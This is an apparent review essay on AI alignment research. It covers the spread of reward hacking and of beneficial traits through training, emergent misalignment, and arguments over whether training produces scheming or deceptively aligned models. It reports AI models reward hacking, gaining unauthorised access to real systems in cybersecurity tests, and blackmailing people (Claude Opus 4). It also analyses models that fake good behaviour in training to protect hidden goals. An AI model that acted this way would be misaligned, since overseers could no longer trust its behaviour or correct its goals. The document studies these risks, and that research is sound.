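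Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work that training a model on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it could raise or lower the model's rate of hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

Hacking does not always carry over strongly even to other kinds of hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found them in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find new exploits and differed mainly in how readily they used them without being asked.

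Developers have begun to look for such effects in the models they release. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. It suggested that new training environments had caused the decrease, but it could not identify a single root cause of the incidents.

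### Rewarding beneficial traits

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads too. They generated conversations that called for 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health and law. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. They trained a baseline model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing.

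The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

The researchers then limited the added conversations to health. Outside health, this model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests. Four of the results were as follows, with higher scores better:

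| Test | Baseline | Health-only beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference was not statistically significant.

The gains depended on the reward as well as the conversations. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward.

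More frequent refusals explain only part of the improvement. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But where neither model refused, the model trained on beneficial traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, so its good behavior probably wasn't limited to prompts that looked artificial.

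The researchers next fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, which usually causes emergent misalignment. Its score on a medical test fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 drop in a model that had received no reinforcement learning. On general alignment questions, however, its score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model, so its behavior stayed closer to the narrow solution of giving bad advice only about medicine. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning in general might have provided this protection, since the comparison model had received none.

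### Whether one mechanism explains both directions

Good and bad behaviour could spread for the same reason. If many tasks depend on a shared tendency, changing it may take less adjustment than learning a separate response for each task. In the two-weight example, changing the target from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of every output, and 90% of the effect still carries over to other questions.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found some evidence of a shared tendency when they compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. Scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of 0.11, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 21% by chance. If every test measured the same scale from good to evil, the correlations should have been much stronger, unless the tests were extremely noisy.

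The existing experiments differ too much to compare directly. Most work on emergent misalignment uses supervised fine-tuning on a small, uniformly harmful data set, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning with mostly standard data. A fairer experiment would start with two copies of one model and the same health conversations, rewarding good answers in one copy and bad answers in the other. If the same mechanism is responsible in both cases, the tests that improve most in the first copy should generally worsen most in the second, after allowing for scores already near the top or bottom of the scale.

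Researchers could also apply Li's measure of distance to beneficial training. If closeness to the training data explains the effects of both harmful and beneficial training, the benefits of health training should fade as test prompts become more distant. The large gain on programming tasks seems to count against this, but a task's topic is a poor guide to its distance in the model's internal activity. The baseline also scored low on programming, which left more room for improvement than on the alignment questions.

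Neither experiment would identify the cause inside the model. To find it, researchers could look for internal changes that harmful training produces and beneficial training reverses, then block those changes during both kinds of training. They would have to identify the changes using several data sets, since the direction from insecure code made the medical model worse. If one mechanism is responsible, blocking the changes should stop both harmful and good behaviour from spreading, but the model should still be able to learn the narrow task. If blocking them stopped only the spread of harm, the spread of good behaviour would need a different explanation.

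## Do unintended goals follow from the number of possible goals?

Some researchers expect capable models to end up with unintended goals because so many unintended goals are possible. In this counting argument, a model that makes plans could behave well in training for the sake of almost any goal, and very few of those goals are intended, so training probably produces an unintended one. A goal here means an outcome the model plans towards, so the argument does not apply to a network that only labels images.

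### The argument as its supporters make it

In the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and most likely it has a mixture of many such preferences. These all produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is more capable or its surroundings change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected people for having offspring without making them care much about the number, as shown by how few people try to donate to sperm and egg banks.

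A more detailed version of this argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (Xu, 2020) compares three types of model that would all score perfectly. An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself. A corrigibly aligned model aims to pursue whatever its training objective turns out to be. A deceptively aligned model has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that training does not change that goal. There is only one intended goal, and there are few ways of pointing to it reliably, but almost any other long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, would give a model the same reason to behave well. The paper concludes that a model picked at random from all those that pursue the training objective would probably be deceptive.

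SGD does not pick goals at random, so the argument needs a further step. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls deceptively aligned models schemers. He rejects a strict version of the argument, which says that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers than not. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have eaten at a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. For models that pursue goals and understand their own situation, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, which he admits is a gut feeling.

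### The order in which a model learns

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger considers two ways training might produce a goal. Under high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models, as happened with the copies of BERT when only their seeds differed. Under low path dependence, runs converge on the same simple solution whatever happens early on, as in grokking. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception in both cases.

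If the path matters, so does the order in which a model learns things. Early in training, a model picks up a rough proxy for the intended goal, such as running to the right in CoinRun. Correcting the proxy brings diminishing returns. Xu points out that once the proxy agrees with the intended goal in 99% of cases, a further correction helps only in the remaining 1%. Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how its own training works. Eventually, its understanding of what training rewards may be more accurate than its own goal.

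SGD could then raise the score by replacing the proxy with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what training rewards. But such pointers are hard to get right, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may end up following a person. SGD could instead keep the proxy and make the model care about coins long after training as well as during it. The model would then have its own reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger thinks this is the shorter path because it changes little and improves the score at once. From then on, the model would score equally well whatever its goal was, so the loss would no longer correct the goal.

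Carlsmith doubts that SGD could easily make this change. SGD moves in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and a goal that extends only slightly into the future may not give the model any reason to go along with training. If a model's goals are a messy set of habits focused on the current task, redirecting all of them to the distant future might take more work than improving them without changing their focus. Training also penalises a long-term goal whenever the model gives up reward now for something later.

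Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that if every long-term goal leads to the same behaviour, nothing stops training from shifting a model from one such goal to another. Behaving well would then fail to protect the model's current goal, even though protecting that goal was the model's reason for behaving well.

### The same count applied to ordinary networks

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the counting argument would also predict that networks never generalise. Networks that have only memorised their training data vastly outnumber those that generalise, because they can give any answers to new inputs, while a network that generalises must give particular ones. By the counting argument, training should therefore produce a network that has only memorised its data, but training usually does not do so.

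Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled functions with seven binary inputs, each defined by a table of 128 rows. If the training data contain 64 of those rows, the other 64 outputs can each be 0 or 1, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) fit the data. If all of these were equally likely, the chance of learning the right one would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. On average, a function chosen this way would get 32 of the unseen rows wrong, and the chance of it getting at least 90% of them right would be about 1 in 220 billion.

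In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained ten-layer networks on 64 examples, using 1,000 random starts for each target function. The networks did far better than chance on simple targets and poorly on very complex ones. In a larger example from Belrose and Pope, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. The number of functions that fit those sums has over 430 million digits, yet the network generalised to new sums.

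Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are random points on the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. A "random goal" is just as ambiguous, because counting concepts, computer programs or weight settings could each give a different answer.

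### Counting with weights

Defenders of the counting argument reply that each possibility should count in proportion to how readily training finds it. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting possibilities this way is equivalent to favoring simple ones. Suppose every description is 100 bits long, but the first 20 bits fully specify a certain simple function. The other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ descriptions produce that function, while only one produces a function that needs all 100 bits. In a neural network, the volume of parameter space that produces a function can play the same role as the number of descriptions.

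The result for the seven-input functions changes if functions with shorter descriptions get more weight. Suppose a function's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. A function that matches the target except on one unseen row needs about 7 more bits to specify which of the 128 rows is the exception, so it has about 1/128 of the target's weight. If each additional exception reduces the weight by the same factor, the target has about 61% of the combined weight of all functions that match it on the seen rows, and the average number of errors on the unseen rows falls from 32 to 0.5.

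Functions unrelated to the target add little weight if the target is simple. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, each with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and only one in 2⁶⁴ of them fits the training rows by chance. Each level of complexity therefore contributes a total weight of about 2⁻⁶⁴, compared with 2⁻²⁰ for a 20-bit target.

The weight given to each function must fall with complexity almost as fast as the number of functions rises. If the weight of a function of complexity K fell as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together outweigh those of complexity 20 by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, before any training data was taken into account. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias of their networks by drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the networks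 generalised much worse on simple targets.

So the overfitting reply defeats a counting argument that weights all goals equally, but not one that weights some goals more than others. To predict unintended goals, however, defenders of the counting argument must show that training gives those goals more weight. Training could do so, because the intended solution need not be the simplest that fits the training data. When the bias was strong, the function that the networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. In the idealised calculation, a 10-bit rule that fitted all 64 training rows would have 1,024 times the weight of the 20-bit target.

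CoinRun provides evidence for both sides. The agents learned to run to the right, but moving the coin in a few levels largely corrected this. Another commenter on the essay notes that countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the agents did not learn them.

Byrnes answers that the CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme. A new training level can expose an agent that only runs right, because that agent fails to get the coin. A capable schemer would get the coin in every training level whatever its real goal was, so extra levels would not rule out any of its possible goals. This is an important difference from memorising, which a larger sample from the same source does expose. But the difference matters only if the model already understands its training and plans around it, and the number of possible goals is no evidence that models will develop that ability.

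Other defenders argue that intended goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable weighting. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replies with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet a selection process that reliably produces legs is not hard to find. We can therefore infer little from an outcome's small share of the possibilities unless we know the selection process.

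### Whether simplicity outweighs speed

If the path of training does not matter, Hubinger expects the outcome to depend mainly on the simplicity and speed of each type of model. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All capable models need similar knowledge and methods, so any difference in simplicity must come from the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the whole of the intended goal, which may be complicated. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal and use its knowledge of the world to work out what its designers want.

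Carlsmith thinks the saving is small, because every capable model already represents the intended goal somewhere in that knowledge and needs only a way to point to it. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code can point to any of them with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. But a small share of the parameters may have a large effect on the odds. If goals were weighted by 2⁻ᴷ, as in the calculation above, a difference of 50 bits would favour the simpler goal by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring only if training favours simple solutions because they free parameters for other uses, and not because they take up more volume in parameter space.

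Training can also select goals that are vastly outnumbered. Carlsmith notes that if schemer-like goals outnumbered other goals by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, then 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining possibilities would be enough. That is very few updates for SGD. But the updates would have to distinguish schemers from other models, and rewards for good behaviour cannot do this if both behave equally well.

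Training might disfavor scheming because it takes extra computation. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should behave well, and it must keep checking whether to stop. Carlsmith considers a network that can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps per input. If reasoning from the goal to good behavior takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of them. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001% of a large model's parameters. On these figures, the share of computation that scheming uses is 1,000 times the share of parameters it saves. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and a model with a memory might not have to repeat the reasoning for every input.

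Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that this will prevent them. Developers build larger models because more computation improves performance, and in one translation experiment the smallest networks that could fit the training data did worst on new data. A strong preference for speed might therefore make models less useful. Carlsmith replies that if scheming slows a model much more than it reduces the model's complexity, even a weak preference for speed could be enough to prevent scheming, and that developers could strengthen this preference by putting models under time pressure.

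Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less. Wheaton bases the estimate in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* on the argument that deceptive alignment requires four properties, one of which is that the model pursues goals at all. These estimates are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, which assumes that the model pursues goals.

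### A family of motives that score well

Redwood Research's 2026 proposal about fitness-seekers gives a reason to expect goals related to selection in training, rather than the intended goal or an arbitrary long-term one. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions affect its reward, the reward affects which behaviour training selects, and selection determines the model's influence after training. A fitness-seeker wants selection, or something close to it in this causal chain, for its own sake, whereas a schemer wants something further along the chain, such as a world full of paperclips, and seeks selection only as a means.

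A schemer and a model that seeks selection for its own sake can each apply a single goal everywhere, which makes both simple. But a schemer also needs a rule for when to stop seeking selection and act on its real goal. Training never uses that rule, so Redwood Research suggests it might gradually disappear, or never form, leaving a model of the other type. If so, the huge number of possible long-term goals makes little difference, because training tends to remove the reasoning that connects them to behaviour.

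Reward-seeking is only one member of this family. In many training methods, an action at step t is reinforced in proportion to its return, which counts only rewards from that step onwards and can give later ones less weight:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5, and a model can choose between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 1 now followed by 3 at the next step. The discounted returns are 3 and 2.5, but the total rewards are 3 and 4. A model whose goal is the highest return for its current action takes the first option, and one whose goal is the highest total reward takes the second. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, as is standard for language models, the two models behave identically, so training cannot favor one over the other.

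Redwood Research acknowledges that a combination of narrower motives could score as well as any of these, and that real models will probably have mixed motives. The argument about unused reasoning also counts partly against one of Redwood's fitness-seekers, the influence-seeker, which must be ready to give up reward when doing so would help it survive selection.

Some earlier objections also apply to reward-seeking. In 2022 Hubinger thought it unlikely that a model would care about reward itself, because reward is complicated to describe in terms of the things a model deals with, such as people. Designers could also change the recorded reward while leaving their instructions the same, and train the model to follow the instructions. Redwood Research defines reward-seeking more loosely, to include aims such as performing well by the training criteria. This definition makes reward-seeking more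 plausible but harder to distinguish from a general habit of doing tasks well.

### Telling goals from behaviour

Belrose and Pope make a more fundamental objection. They regard a goal as a convenient description of a network's behaviour, not a separate part that training fills with one of many possible goals. Even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery.

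This objection weakens any argument based on counting possible goals, but it does not settle how a model will behave in new situations. Belrose and Pope themselves hold that two agents with different goals must behave differently in some possible scenario. This leaves open which scenarios those are and whether the model will encounter them.

Experiments such as those on CoinRun and o3 have shown a good deal about how models behave, but researchers have to infer from that behaviour whether a model has a lasting goal. The o3 results, for instance, fit a fitness-seeker and a schemer equally well.

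In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose looking at unusual cases and cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4. The blackmail is evidence that good behaviour in ordinary cases does not extend to all others, but it could be a response specific to that scenario rather than the result of a goal the model pursues everywhere. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could refute.

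The competing views predict different results for models trained with different seeds. Researchers could give several such models what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which a model really gets full control of its weights and training inside an isolated system. If the models pursued unrelated long-term goals, that would be strong evidence for the counting argument and against Belrose and Pope. If they all set their own reward to the maximum, that would be evidence for reward-seeking. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a schemer might distrust the offer or wait for a better one.

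Researchers could also test the claim about unused reasoning with experiments. They could train a model to scheme for a known goal, continue with ordinary training that gives it no opportunity to act on that goal, and then give it one. If the scheming had disappeared, that would support Redwood Research's argument. If it survived without lowering the model's score, the speed argument against schemers would be weaker.

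Researchers could study the order of learning by comparing saved versions of a model from before and after it understood its own training. If Hubinger's account is right, the model's goal will stop moving towards the intended one at about that point, even if its score keeps rising. Researchers could not confirm this from behaviour alone, because a schemer would also give the intended answers. They would also need a way to identify the goal from the model's internal activity.
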